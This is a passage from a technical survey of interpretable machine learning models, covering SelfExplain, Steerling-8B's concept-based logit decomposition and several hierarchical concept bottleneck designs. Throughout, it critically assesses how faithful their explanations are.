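*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) starts from a pretrained encoder that turns every word of a sentence into a vector. A parser then builds the sentence's syntax tree, which groups words into phrases and smaller phrases into larger ones. Every group in the tree can appear in the explanation, so "the good soup" and "good" are both candidates. Rajagopal and colleagues call these groups concepts, but they are pieces of the input rather than properties like "sarcastic tone".

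The vector $u_j$ for phrase $j$ is the average of its word vectors. For the whole sentence, the model uses the encoder's own summary vector $u_S$, and it predicts the class from that vector alone:

$$l_Y = \text{softmax}(W_y\,g(u_S) + b_y)$$

Here $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $l_Y$ holds one probability for each class. A standard classifier works the same way.

The local layer scores each phrase by comparing it with the sentence:

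$$t_j = g(u_j) - g(u_S), \qquad s_j = \text{softmax}(W_v\,t_j + b_v)$$

Rajagopal and colleagues interpret $s_j$ as the class probabilities without phrase $j$. The phrase's score is the probability of the predicted class in $l_Y$ minus its probability in $s_j$. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and $s_j$ gives it 0.40, the phrase scores 0.55.

"Without phrase $j$" is a loose description, because the layer never deletes the phrase and reruns the encoder. The encoder has already mixed information from the phrase into the summary vector, and a separate set of learned weights, $W_v$, turns the difference into probabilities. The 0.55 is therefore a learned estimate, and nothing in the design makes it match the effect of actually deleting the phrase.

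The global layer searches a store of all the phrases in the training set. Each stored phrase has a vector $q$, the average of its words' embeddings, and the layer retrieves the five or ten phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence:

$$d(u_S, q) = \frac{u_S \cdot q}{\|u_S\|\,\|q\|}$$

The embeddings change during training, so the program recomputes the store at regular intervals.

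One film review in the test data criticized "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative". The model classified it as negative, and its top local phrases were "comprehensible" and "the lack of". It also retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed" from the training set. Another review described a film as corny and predictable but still heart-warming. The model correctly classified it as positive, although "corny" and "schmaltzy" were among the top local phrases.

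Both layers also have to predict the class themselves. The global layer does so from a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases, and the local layer from a weighted sum of the $s_j$:

$$l_G = \text{softmax}\Bigl(W_u\,g\bigl(\textstyle\sum_k w_k q_k\bigr) + b_u\Bigr), \qquad l_L = \sum_{j \neq S} w_j\,s_j$$

Training minimises the three classification errors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_L$$

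In the main experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. The extra terms change the encoder, because the phrase vectors have to carry information about the class. However, removing both layers after training would not change the classifier's predictions. SelfExplain is therefore self-explaining under the definition of Ji and colleagues, but not under the stricter definition of Gao and colleagues.

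Rajagopal and colleagues measured the layers' agreement with the classifier as an F1 score. On film reviews, it was 96.6% for the local layer and 100% for the global layer. But the classifier and both layers learned the same labels from the same encoder, so they could easily agree on the class while relying on different evidence.

The retrieved phrases have weaker support than the local scores. Rajagopal and colleagues call them the most influential phrases in the training set, but the layer selects them by similarity, which doesn't show that the model would have predicted anything else without them. In one comparison, they dropped "very" from "a very charming and often affecting journey" and added "of people" at the end. The top local phrases changed to include "of people", while the retrieved phrases stayed the same. Rajagopal and colleagues count this as stability, but it may only mean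 that the summary vector hardly changed. The retrieved phrases also included "submerged", which has no obvious connection to a film being charming.

### How Steerling-8B splits an output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how Steerling-8B puts its concepts between the main network and the output. They are part of Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in the results they report.

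A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a vector $h$, the hidden state, and takes its dot product with a vector $W_y$ for every possible token $y$. The result is the token's logit, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learns to fill in tokens that a mask token has replaced. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the position it is most confident about first.

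The concept module rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of three vectors before it reaches the output layer:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first, $\hat k$, comes from concepts with names, which Madsen and colleagues call known concepts. The second, $\hat u$, comes from concepts that the model develops in training without names, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. Two small networks, $f$ and $f'$, read the hidden state and give each concept an activation between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies each activation by a learned vector for that concept:

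$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \quad \hat k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i K_i, \qquad u = \sigma(f'(h)), \quad \hat u = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

The model has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. In its final form, it uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones at each position.

Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, the logit splits in the same way:

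$$\ell_y = \sum_{i} k_i\,(W_y^\top K_i) \;+\; \sum_{j} u_j\,(W_y^\top U_j) \;+\; W_y^\top \varepsilon$$

The share of a named concept is its term in the first sum, $k_i\,(W_y^\top K_i)$. In an invented example, the model writes "goal" with a logit of 6.0. The concept "football" contributes 2.7, "match commentary" 0.6, unnamed concepts 1.9 and the residual 0.8. To explain a whole passage, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's shares over the passage's tokens.

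*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without the residual, $\bar h = \hat k + \hat u$, in which only concept vectors reach the output layer. Madsen and colleagues tested both versions and kept the residual because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

### Where the 33,732 concepts came from

Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs made one with a pipeline it calls Atlas. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and computer code, into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small-3.1, an existing language model, then tagged each passage. A passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game received tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

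This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The pipeline grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so "missing pet" and "missing dog" would share a cluster. It dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral classified as incoherent, and Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and adding short fixed lists of tones, demographic references and alignment-related categories brought the total to 33,732.

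A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, around 11 billion passages. Steerling treats these labels as correct. Madsen and colleagues had Mistral rate how well concepts fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly or tangentially related and 3 means moderately present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, but the smaller model's predictions on new passages averaged 2.94. Mistral's ratings may be too low, since people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 higher. Mistral had also named the concepts it was rating. Systematic errors in the labels would do the most harm, as they did in the image models of Schmalwasser and colleagues.

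### The four losses and the use of true labels

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary error in predicting masked tokens, computed from $\bar h$.

The concept loss trains the named activations to match the labels. The labels apply to whole passages and don't say which token expresses the concept, so the loss first computes the probability that concept $c$ appears at least once among the passage's masked tokens:

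$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. The loss then depends on whether the passage carries the label for $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \begin{cases} -\log k_c^{\text{chunk}} & \text{if the passage has the label} \\ -\log\bigl(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\bigr) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

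Madsen and colleagues describe the labels as positive-only, meaning that a missing label doesn't show that a concept is absent. But the second case penalises the model for activating any concept the labelling model left out.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply everything the named ones leave out. If $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the named part computed from the labels instead of the model's predictions, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of masked positions, then

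$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl\|\hat u_t - (h_t - \hat k_t^{\text{GT}})\bigr\|^2$$

The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating what the named ones already contain. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the vectors $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, with one row $t$ for each masked position and the average row subtracted, and let $d$ be the length of the vectors:

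$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|-1}\cdot\frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\sum_{b=1}^{d}\Bigl(\sum_{t}\Phi_{ta}\,\Psi_{tb}\Bigr)^2$$

This is small when no part of one vector rises and falls in step with a part of the other. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

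The predicted activations are useless at the start, so training replaces $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ when it forms $\bar h$. The probability of this replacement starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens. Training also replaces the unnamed part with its target, $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$, in the same way. In a second run of 150 billion tokens, the replacement probability for the named part falls from 0.5 to zero, and the unnamed part is always the model's own prediction.

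The substitution also limits leakage, much as independent training does in Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models. By the last part of training, however, Steerling is closer to their joint training, so it loses this protection. Training changes in this way because no labels are available when someone uses the model.

### What backs each of the three explanations

The concept shares come directly from the sum that gives the logit, without sampling or approximation. Setting the activation of "football" to zero and leaving the rest of the sum unchanged lowers the logit of "goal" by exactly 2.7, from 6.0 to 3.3. As with SENN, the exact figure applies to edits inside the model, and removing the football talk from the prompt could have a different effect.

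Steerling scores the prompt's words with integrated gradients, a method also used on standard models after training. Its advantage is its baseline, the vector of its mask token, which stood for missing text throughout training. Other baselines can be meaningful input themselves, as the black image showed. The final training stage, which taught the model to follow instructions, masked users' messages as well as replies so that masked prompts would remain a normal input.

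That makes the scores more credible, but they are still estimates. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when the mask replaces it, but they compute integrated gradients instead. Integrated gradients usually move all the words away from the baseline together, so when two words matter only in combination, each word's score may differ from the effect of masking it. Madsen and colleagues also describe the path from mask to word as running through states that the model was trained on. This is true only of the two ends, because ordinary training text contains no token halfway between the mask and "striker".

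The program selects the listed training passages by similarity alone. It averages Steerling's internal vectors over a passage the model has written. Another small network converts the average into the format of a separate embedding model, which had indexed the 11 billion training passages, and the program looks up the nearest ones. Madsen and colleagues don't claim these passages caused the output, since estimating their causal effect would be impractical at this scale.

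Even as a measure of similarity, the list is less direct than their own definition, which says that similarity should come from the model's own representation. The index uses another model's representation. In a test of 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the approximate search works, but it doesn't show whether the conversion preserves similarity as Steerling represents it.

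A multi-grained explanation can be faithful at one level and not at another. For example, an explanation might give "football" as the top concept, "striker" as the top word and a match report as the closest training passage. Only the concept share gives an exact effect. The word score is an estimate, and the match report may have had no effect on the output, so it would be a mistake to treat the three as views of the same process.

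Ismail and colleagues also apply integrated gradients to the concept activations to trace which words in the prompt activated "football". Combined with the concept shares, this gives a chain from words to concepts to output. The chain is an estimate because its first step, from words to concepts, is estimated, even though the step from concepts to output is exact.

### Whether the model only looks interpretable

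A sceptic could object that the concept loss trains the model to display concepts it may not use, because it rewards the model for activating "football" on passages labelled as football whether or not that information affects the output. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to probes. They answer that in Steerling the activations are part of the sum that produces the logit, and that the sum is exact.

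This partly answers the objection. Removing SelfExplain's explanation layers changes no prediction, whereas setting a Steerling activation to zero changes the logit by a known amount. But the edit works only if the residual $\varepsilon$ keeps its old value. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$, the three parts always add up to $h$, and recomputing the residual after the edit would cancel the edit. In normal use, the output layer receives the same vector $h$ that it would without the concept module.

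The exactness of the split is very little evidence of how interpretable the model is, because the split would be just as exact with random concept vectors and randomly assigned names. It would also be exact for a standard model if $h$ were written as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error.

The training matters more, because it randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the second run, which pushes the model to base more of its prediction on the concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of the summed absolute sizes of the three terms, which was 0.876 after the second run. But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and the unnamed ones were trained to capture what the named ones miss. In the "goal" example, concepts contribute 5.2 of the 6.0, or 87%, but named concepts contribute only 3.3, or 55%.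 Madsen and colleagues warn that a large residual could leave a split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". A large contribution from unnamed concepts would be nearly as bad for a reader who wants named reasons.

The strongest remaining part of the objection is that a concept's name can mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its share would correctly predict the effect of editing it, but its name would still be misleading. The losses make this less likely but do not rule it out. The independence loss adjusts only the unnamed concepts and detects only linear overlap. The concept loss checks whether a concept is active in the right passages, but small differences in its activation could still carry other information.

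Steering means adding a concept's vector to the hidden state to make the model write about that concept. It worked poorly after the main run. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added their vectors, a problem they associate with rarer concepts. They then trained the model to activate a concept whenever its vector was added and to favour words typical of that concept. Steering improved, but partly because they had trained the model for that kind of test, so the improvement is not fully independent evidence.

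## Concepts arranged from coarse to fine

In most of the concept layers described so far, the concepts form a flat list. "Has wings", "black wings" and "red shoulder patch" are separate entries, and the model doesn't record that the last two are details of the first. A reader can't ask for more or less detail, and anyone who corrects one entry has to correct the related ones separately. Since about 2022, researchers have tried several ways of arranging concepts in levels.

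Yang, Wen and Mian (2022), in *Multi-Grained Interpretable Network for Image Recognition*, built an early example from ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with patches from training images. They average each bird species' prototypes, weighted by their importance in ProtoPNet's last layer, and then repeatedly merge the most similar species. Cutting this process at two distances gives a tree with four levels, for example birds, seabirds, gulls and western gull. Each branching point has its own prototypes, which only need to distinguish between its branches. The network first classifies the bird as a seabird, then as a gull, and finally as a particular species of gull. Its explanation is its path through the tree, with the prototypes that matched at each step.

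The levels in this tree are levels of classes. Later designs also define levels by network depth, image region size or the meaning of the concepts.

### Levels taken from different depths

Image networks usually detect colours and textures in their early layers and parts of objects in their later ones. Prototype networks tend to take their explanations from the last layer only. Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, take concepts from four depths of the same network. At each depth the network outputs a grid of vectors, and MCPNet cuts every vector into short segments, usually of 32 numbers, with one segment for each concept. For each segment it gathers the values from every position in every training image and finds their main direction, $p$, which serves as the concept's prototype. An image's response to the concept is the best match anywhere in the grid, rescaled to lie between 0 and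 1:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 + \max_z \cos(z, p)\Bigr)$$

The responses from all four depths together form a profile of the image. MCPNet has no final layer of class weights. Instead, it averages the profiles of each class's training images and chooses the class whose average profile is closest to that of the new image. It measures closeness with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$:

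$$J(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Training pulls each image's profile towards the average for its own class and pushes it away from the averages for other classes. A second loss term penalises segments of the same layer that carry similar information. In one network, this penalty reduced the average similarity between segments from around 0.5 to below 0.1, and without it many prototypes were near-duplicates.

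In a standard network, an early layer can affect the output only through later layers. MCPNet also uses early responses, such as a response to a colour, directly in the comparison, so they are part of the calculation that the explanation describes. Wang and colleagues show a photograph of a bobcat that a prototype network using only the last layer mistook for a fox. MCPNet classified it correctly, and its explanation included prototypes that seemed to stand for white, brown and a dappled pattern as well as for the animal. As in SENN, these names are guesses based on the images that best match each prototype.

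MCPNet has concepts at several levels but does not link them in a hierarchy, so nothing connects the dappled pattern to the bobcat prototype. Someone could overwrite the response for a colour and repeat the comparison, but the responses from later layers would not change.

### Whole-image concepts that switch patch concepts on

A flat concept layer that uses CLIP compares each concept with the whole image. If the image shows an elephant, "tusks" may score highly even when the tusks are out of view, because elephants and tusks often appear together in CLIP's training data. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) therefore uses two sets of concepts. CLIP compares the coarse concepts with the whole image and the fine ones with individual patches, treating each patch as a separate image.

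Every concept also has an on-off switch. For a coarse concept $h$, a small trained layer computes the probability that the switch is on from CLIP's vector for the image, $E(x)$:

$$P(z_h = 1) = \sigma\bigl(w_h^\top E(x)\bigr)$$

The fine concepts have a switch for each patch, computed in the same way from the patch's own vector. Each coarse concept has its own list of attributes. If $z_{p,h}$ is the list of switches for the attributes of concept $h$ in patch $p$, the switches that finally apply are

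$$Z_p \propto \sum_h z_h\, z_{p,h}$$

When "elephant" is off and "arctic fox" is on, "tusks" cannot contribute in any patch, while "white fur" can contribute wherever its own switch is on. The model then scores the classes using each patch's active attributes and keeps each class's highest score across patches. A second output uses only the coarse concepts, and training penalises errors in both outputs.

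In this arrangement, a fine detail can count only if a coarse concept it belongs to is switched on. If the model wrongly switches off "arctic fox", it also loses the white fur, however clearly a patch shows it. A flat list doesn't have this problem. "Arctic fox" is also a strange concept to explain a prediction with, because it is one of the classes. When the coarse concepts are class names, only the patch level gives a reason for the prediction. Panousis and colleagues suggest class names as coarse concepts for ImageNet, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues filtered such names out.

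### Sub-concepts inside a parent concept

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, start from concept embedding models, which mix a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. Their network, Deep-HiCEM, computes the vectors for a sub-concept from its parent's vector instead of from the image representation. Take "fruit" with the sub-concepts "apple" and "pear":

1. The backbone turns the image into a representation $h$, and one layer turns $h$ into a preliminary vector for "fruit is present", $c_i^{+\prime}$. Another layer produces $c_i^{-\prime}$ for "fruit is absent".
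2. Further layers compute a pair of vectors for "apple" and a pair for "pear" from $c_i^{+\prime}$, and the network mixes each pair according to that sub-concept's probability. If "apple" has sub-concepts such as "red apple", the same steps repeat inside it.
3. A final layer compresses the mixed vectors for "apple" and "pear" into a single vector, $c_i^{+}$, which replaces the preliminary one.
4. The network mixes this vector with the one for "fruit is absent", according to the probability of "fruit".

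Information about apples can therefore reach the prediction only through "fruit". If "fruit" has a probability of 0.2, the vector that carries "apple" has a weight of 0.2. A concept can also have sub-concepts that apply only when it is absent, and these pass through its "absent" vector.

The training labels cover only the top level of concepts. To find the finer ones, Hill and colleagues train an ordinary concept embedding model on labels such as "contains fruit" and look for structure inside its vectors. The vectors contain information beyond their labels, which is a drawback for anyone reading the explanation but makes it possible to find finer concepts. A sparse autoencoder with two levels splits each vector into a few active entries out of 4,096, and each active entry into a few out of 512 finer ones, which can be active only if their parent is. The entries then supply labels for training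 the Deep-HiCEM.

Hill and colleagues tested the method on 12,000 kitchen images they had generated, in which the model has to recognise one of 12 recipes from the ingredients. The model received labels for groups such as fruit, but not for apples or for green apples. The researchers measured how well the discovered concepts separated images with and without the items whose labels were withheld, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. These averages include only the concepts that matched a withheld label well enough (above 0.7), but a person using the model would also see the rest.

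Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, represent concepts along the coordinate axes inside a network instead of adding a concept layer. Their method replaces a normalisation step in a standard network with two operations. The first, whitening, makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, producing $\psi(z)$. The second, a rotation $Q$, lines up the axes with concepts. Each high-level concept, such as "nape colour", has a group of axes $S$. Some of these have a label, such as "white nape", and at least one has none.

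Training chooses the rotation to maximise, apart from some averaging over images,

$$\sum_{\text{fully labelled}} q_k^\top \psi(z) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{partly labelled}} \max_{j \in S} q_j^\top \psi(z)$$

where $q_k$ is the axis for concept $k$. An image with the label "white nape" pulls the white axis towards itself. An image known only to show some nape colour pulls whichever axis in the group already responds most. Suppose a blue nape gets a response of 0.3 on the black axis, 0.2 on the white one and 0.6 on the free one. Training then turns the free axis further towards blue napes. Barton and colleagues tried exactly this, with labels for black, green, red and white napes but none for blue, and the free axis came to respond mainly to birds with blue napes. The labelled axes were not all so clean. Several of the top images for "green nape" showed birds in front of green foliage.

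The grouping helps most when the reader already knows which part of the bird is in question. For 36 bird sub-concepts in one network, the axes scored 0.865 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale when the comparison covered only sub-concepts within the same high-level concept, but 0.616 when it covered all of them. An axis for white napes that also responds to white bellies scores lower only in the wider comparison. So a high value on the "white nape" axis is fairly good evidence that a nape is white, but much weaker evidence that the image shows a nape.

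The network uses the concept axes to compute its prediction, but several ordinary layers can follow them. A reader can then see that "white nape" is active, but not how much it contributed to the prediction, which a linear concept layer would show.

### Levels that follow the classes

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each level of concepts with a level of classes. Its model, HIL-CBM, extends the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues. GPT-4 sorts the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 broader ones, such as "dog", and lists useful features for both levels. "Has fur" might help to recognise a dog, and "black and white fur" a border collie. One backbone feeds two concept layers, each trained to reproduce CLIP's scores. There is a classifier for each level of classes, and it uses only the concepts from that level.

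Two training terms encourage the levels to agree. One penalises the model when heat maps show the two concept layers relying on different regions of the image. The other penalises pairs of predictions that don't lie on one path through the class tree, such as "golden retriever" and "cat". With both terms, the fine prediction belonged to the predicted coarse class for 89.6% of bird photographs and 84.4% of ImageNet photographs. Without the second term, the figures were 87.5% and 80.8%. Even with both terms, the model explains two incompatible predictions for roughly one ImageNet photograph in six.

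When the two levels disagree about the coarse class, the fine prediction is more often right. It fell within the correct coarse class for 87.8% of ImageNet photographs, whereas the coarse classifier was right for about 82%. Xie and colleagues describe the coarse layer as a novice that recognises the general type of object and the fine layer as an expert that narrows it down, but the fine classifier doesn't use the coarse layer's result. Deleting the coarse half of the trained model wouldn't change any fine predictions, as with SelfExplain's explanation layers. The coarse concepts therefore explain why the model answered "dog" but not why it answered "border collie".

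In the concept flow models of Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, every level does affect the final answer. They average CLIP's image vectors for each class, cluster the classes into a tree, and remove branching points that separate their classes poorly. A language model names the remaining branching points and proposes concepts, and a sparse regression picks a small set for each one. At a branching point $v$, the model compares the image vector $z$ with the local concepts $C_v$ and turns the results into probabilities for the branches:

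$$p_{v \to j}(x) = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(z\, C_v^\top)\, W_v}{T_v}\right)$$

$W_v$ holds the concept weights, and $T_v$ controls how decisive the choice is. A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a correction factor learned for that class.

Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 0.95 for "animal" over "vehicle", then 0.9 for "domesticated", then 0.8 for "cat". Ignoring the correction factor, the final score is $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.68$. The explanation has three short steps, each with its own concepts. For one real photograph of a cat, the model used "facial markings" and "fur texture" at the first step, "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" at the second, and details of the whiskers at the third. For the same photograph, a flat model also activated "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

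The model compares the scores of all the classes before it answers, so it can still be right after a mistake at the top level. If "animal" got only 0.45 and "vehicle" 0.55, the cat would still score $0.45 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. With four kinds of vehicle sharing the 0.55, the highest-scoring one might get $0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.22$, and the model would still answer "cat". A reader who followed the most probable branch from the top would reach the wrong class, so the explanation has to start from the winning class and trace its path back.

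Errors can still accumulate. If three decisions are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. Wang and Paschke found that deeper trees were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same, which they attributed to accumulating errors and to having fewer concepts at each branching point. Removing branching points helped but made the explanation less detailed. The tree also doesn't ensure that the concepts are visible in the image. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the model activated "orange streaks", although the bird had none.

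### How much shorter the explanations are

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the concept flow model used about 7 concepts per class, compared with about 57 for two flat models. On the bird photographs it used 109, compared with 358 for the one flat model tested. The models had similar accuracy on each dataset. However, Wang and Paschke trained all these models without a sparsity penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues' flat models, trained with one, need only 25 to 35 weights per class, so a flat list can also be short. The 109 concepts are still a long list, even though a tree divides them into steps.

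Dividing concepts into coarse and fine levels may be more useful than the saving. A reader who only wants to know why the model predicted an animal can stop after the first step of the concept flow model. In a Deep-HiCEM, a reader can look at "fruit" and ignore the varieties of apple. A sparse flat list doesn't offer this choice, because it contains whichever concepts best separate the classes, and these may all be fine details.

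More levels also mean more statements to check. Where a flat model can be wrong about "apple", a model with three levels can also be wrong about "fruit" or "green apple", and its statements at different levels can contradict each other.

### Measuring whether the levels contradict each other

A model that detects a school but no building contradicts itself. Hierarchical consistency measures how often this doesn't happen. It is the share of active fine concepts whose parent concept is also active:

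$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{active fine concepts without an active parent}}{\text{active fine concepts}}$$

If 40 fine concepts are active and 6 of them lack an active parent, the consistency is $1 - 6/40 = 0.85$. The measure does not count parents without an active child, because a model may well recognise a building without identifying its type.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) proposes this measure and a model designed to score well on it. The model places concepts and images in hyperbolic space, a curved space where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. Each concept has a cone pointing away from the centre, which is wide for general concepts near the centre and narrow for specific ones further out. All the positions come from an existing vision-language model trained to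 put specific descriptions inside the cones of more general ones.

A concept is active if the image lies inside its cone, or close enough to it:

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi(z, c_i)}{\omega(c_i)}\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is half the width of the cone, $\phi$ is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, and $\eta$ sets how strict the test is. For example, let $\eta$ be 1.3. If the cone for "building" has a half-width of 25° and the image lies at 20°, the activation is $1.3 - 20/25 = 0.5$. If the cone for "school" has a half-width of 10° and the image lies at 14°, the result is $1.3 - 14/10 = -0.1$, so "school" is inactive. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the activations. Uyterlinde and colleagues call the method post-hoc, in the same loose sense as post-hoc bottleneck models.

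They compared it with a flat label-free model, adjusted to have the same number of active concepts. Without this adjustment, a model could reach perfect consistency by activating everything. The results for SUN397, a collection of photographs of scenes, and for ImageNet were:

| Strictness ($\eta$) | SUN397, flat | SUN397, hyperbolic | ImageNet, flat | ImageNet, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
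| 1.5 (loosest) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 (strictest) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The hyperbolic model was more consistent in every comparison. The two models in the table use different vision-language models, but the advantage remained when both used the same one. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the activations as hierarchically consistent "by construction", but the table doesn't support that. At the strictest setting on SUN397, about five in six active fine concepts had no active parent. The geometry would guarantee consistency only if every specific concept's cone lay entirely inside its parent's, which training encourages but doesn't ensure. Consistency is also lowest where the explanations are shortest, although readers would most want it there.

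The figures cover only parent-child pairs confirmed by WordNet, a database of word meanings, and only 618 of the 1,935 concepts for SUN397 appear in WordNet. Consistency also doesn't measure whether a concept is right. A model that activates both "school" and "building" for a photograph of a dog is consistent. A design can easily avoid contradictions between coarse and fine concepts. In the coarse-to-fine model of Panousis and colleagues, for example, a fine concept counts only if a coarse one is active, but the coarse concept can still be wrong.

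### Correcting the level where the error lies

With a flat list of concepts, a person who sees that the model has mistaken a ball for an apple has to find and correct every concept the mistake affected. In a hierarchy, correcting one concept can also correct related ones. A Deep-HiCEM can apply a correction to broader concepts too. For example, confirming that an apple is present implies that fruit is present, so the model can update both. If it changed only "apple", a low probability for "fruit" might almost cancel the correction.

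Hill and colleagues measured how correcting concepts affects the final prediction and found that the effect depends on the concepts' level. Corrections to the top-level concepts, for which the model had real labels, worked as well as they did in an earlier version with only one layer of sub-concepts. Corrections to the discovered concepts mostly improved accuracy, but some had no effect and others made it worse. The harmful corrections were most noticeable on the kitchen images, the only data set with true labels for both discovered levels.

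Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause, which seems plausible. A concept matched to "apple" may respond to round red things instead. A person who correctly marks it "present" for a green apple would then give the model false information. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained x-ray model had a similar problem. For now, corrections are more reliable at the level where people supplied the labels than at the finer levels that the hierarchy was supposed to add.

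When a person suppresses "animal" in a hyperbolic model, the model also suppresses the more specific concepts whose positions lie inside the cone for "animal". No single cone width works for both general and specific concepts, so Uyterlinde and colleagues fitted a rule for the width on 10,000 pairs of words from WordNet. For misclassified images, they then suppressed a concept that had contributed to the error but was absent from the image. This corrected the prediction for 19% more images than in the flat model.

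That result doesn't isolate the effect of passing corrections on, since the two models also compute their activations differently. Adding WordNet's hierarchy to the flat model brought no measurable benefit, but this was a weak test because none of the concepts that contributed most had children in WordNet. Passing corrections on can also remove correct concepts. If "fur" happens to lie inside the cone for "dog", a person who rightly rules out "dog" in a picture of a cat will also remove "fur".

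HIL-CBM allows a person to correct the coarse class itself. In one example where both the coarse and fine predictions were wrong, Xie and colleagues corrected the coarse class and then restricted the fine classifier to classes within it, which produced the right answer. The restriction is an extra step, needed because changing a coarse concept would not otherwise change the fine prediction. The example doesn't show how often such corrections would work, and Xie and colleagues consider a fair quantitative test difficult because the results depend so much on which concepts a person chooses to edit.

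### Several levels for a standard model

Post-hoc methods can also explain standard networks at several levels. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) gives a method for scoring groups of words or image regions. For a given group, it splits the output of each layer of the trained network into a part due to the group and a part due to everything else. The group's part of the final output is its score. The method starts with single words and repeatedly merges neighbouring groups that affect each other strongly, which produces a tree of scores.

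In an invented example, the tree gives −0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "very" and 1.2 to "good" in the phrase "not very good". It then gives 1.9 to "very good" and −1.5 to the whole phrase. A reader can see that the model handles the negation, which the word scores alone would not show. SelfExplain also scores phrases of different sizes, but only after special training.

*Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes ReFine, a post-hoc method for networks that process graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. ReFine first trains a separate explainer on many graphs to identify which parts are typical of each predicted class, then adjusts it to the graph being explained. For a molecule that the network classifies as toxic, the first stage might identify a group of atoms common to many toxic molecules, and the second the particular bonds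 that mattered in this one.

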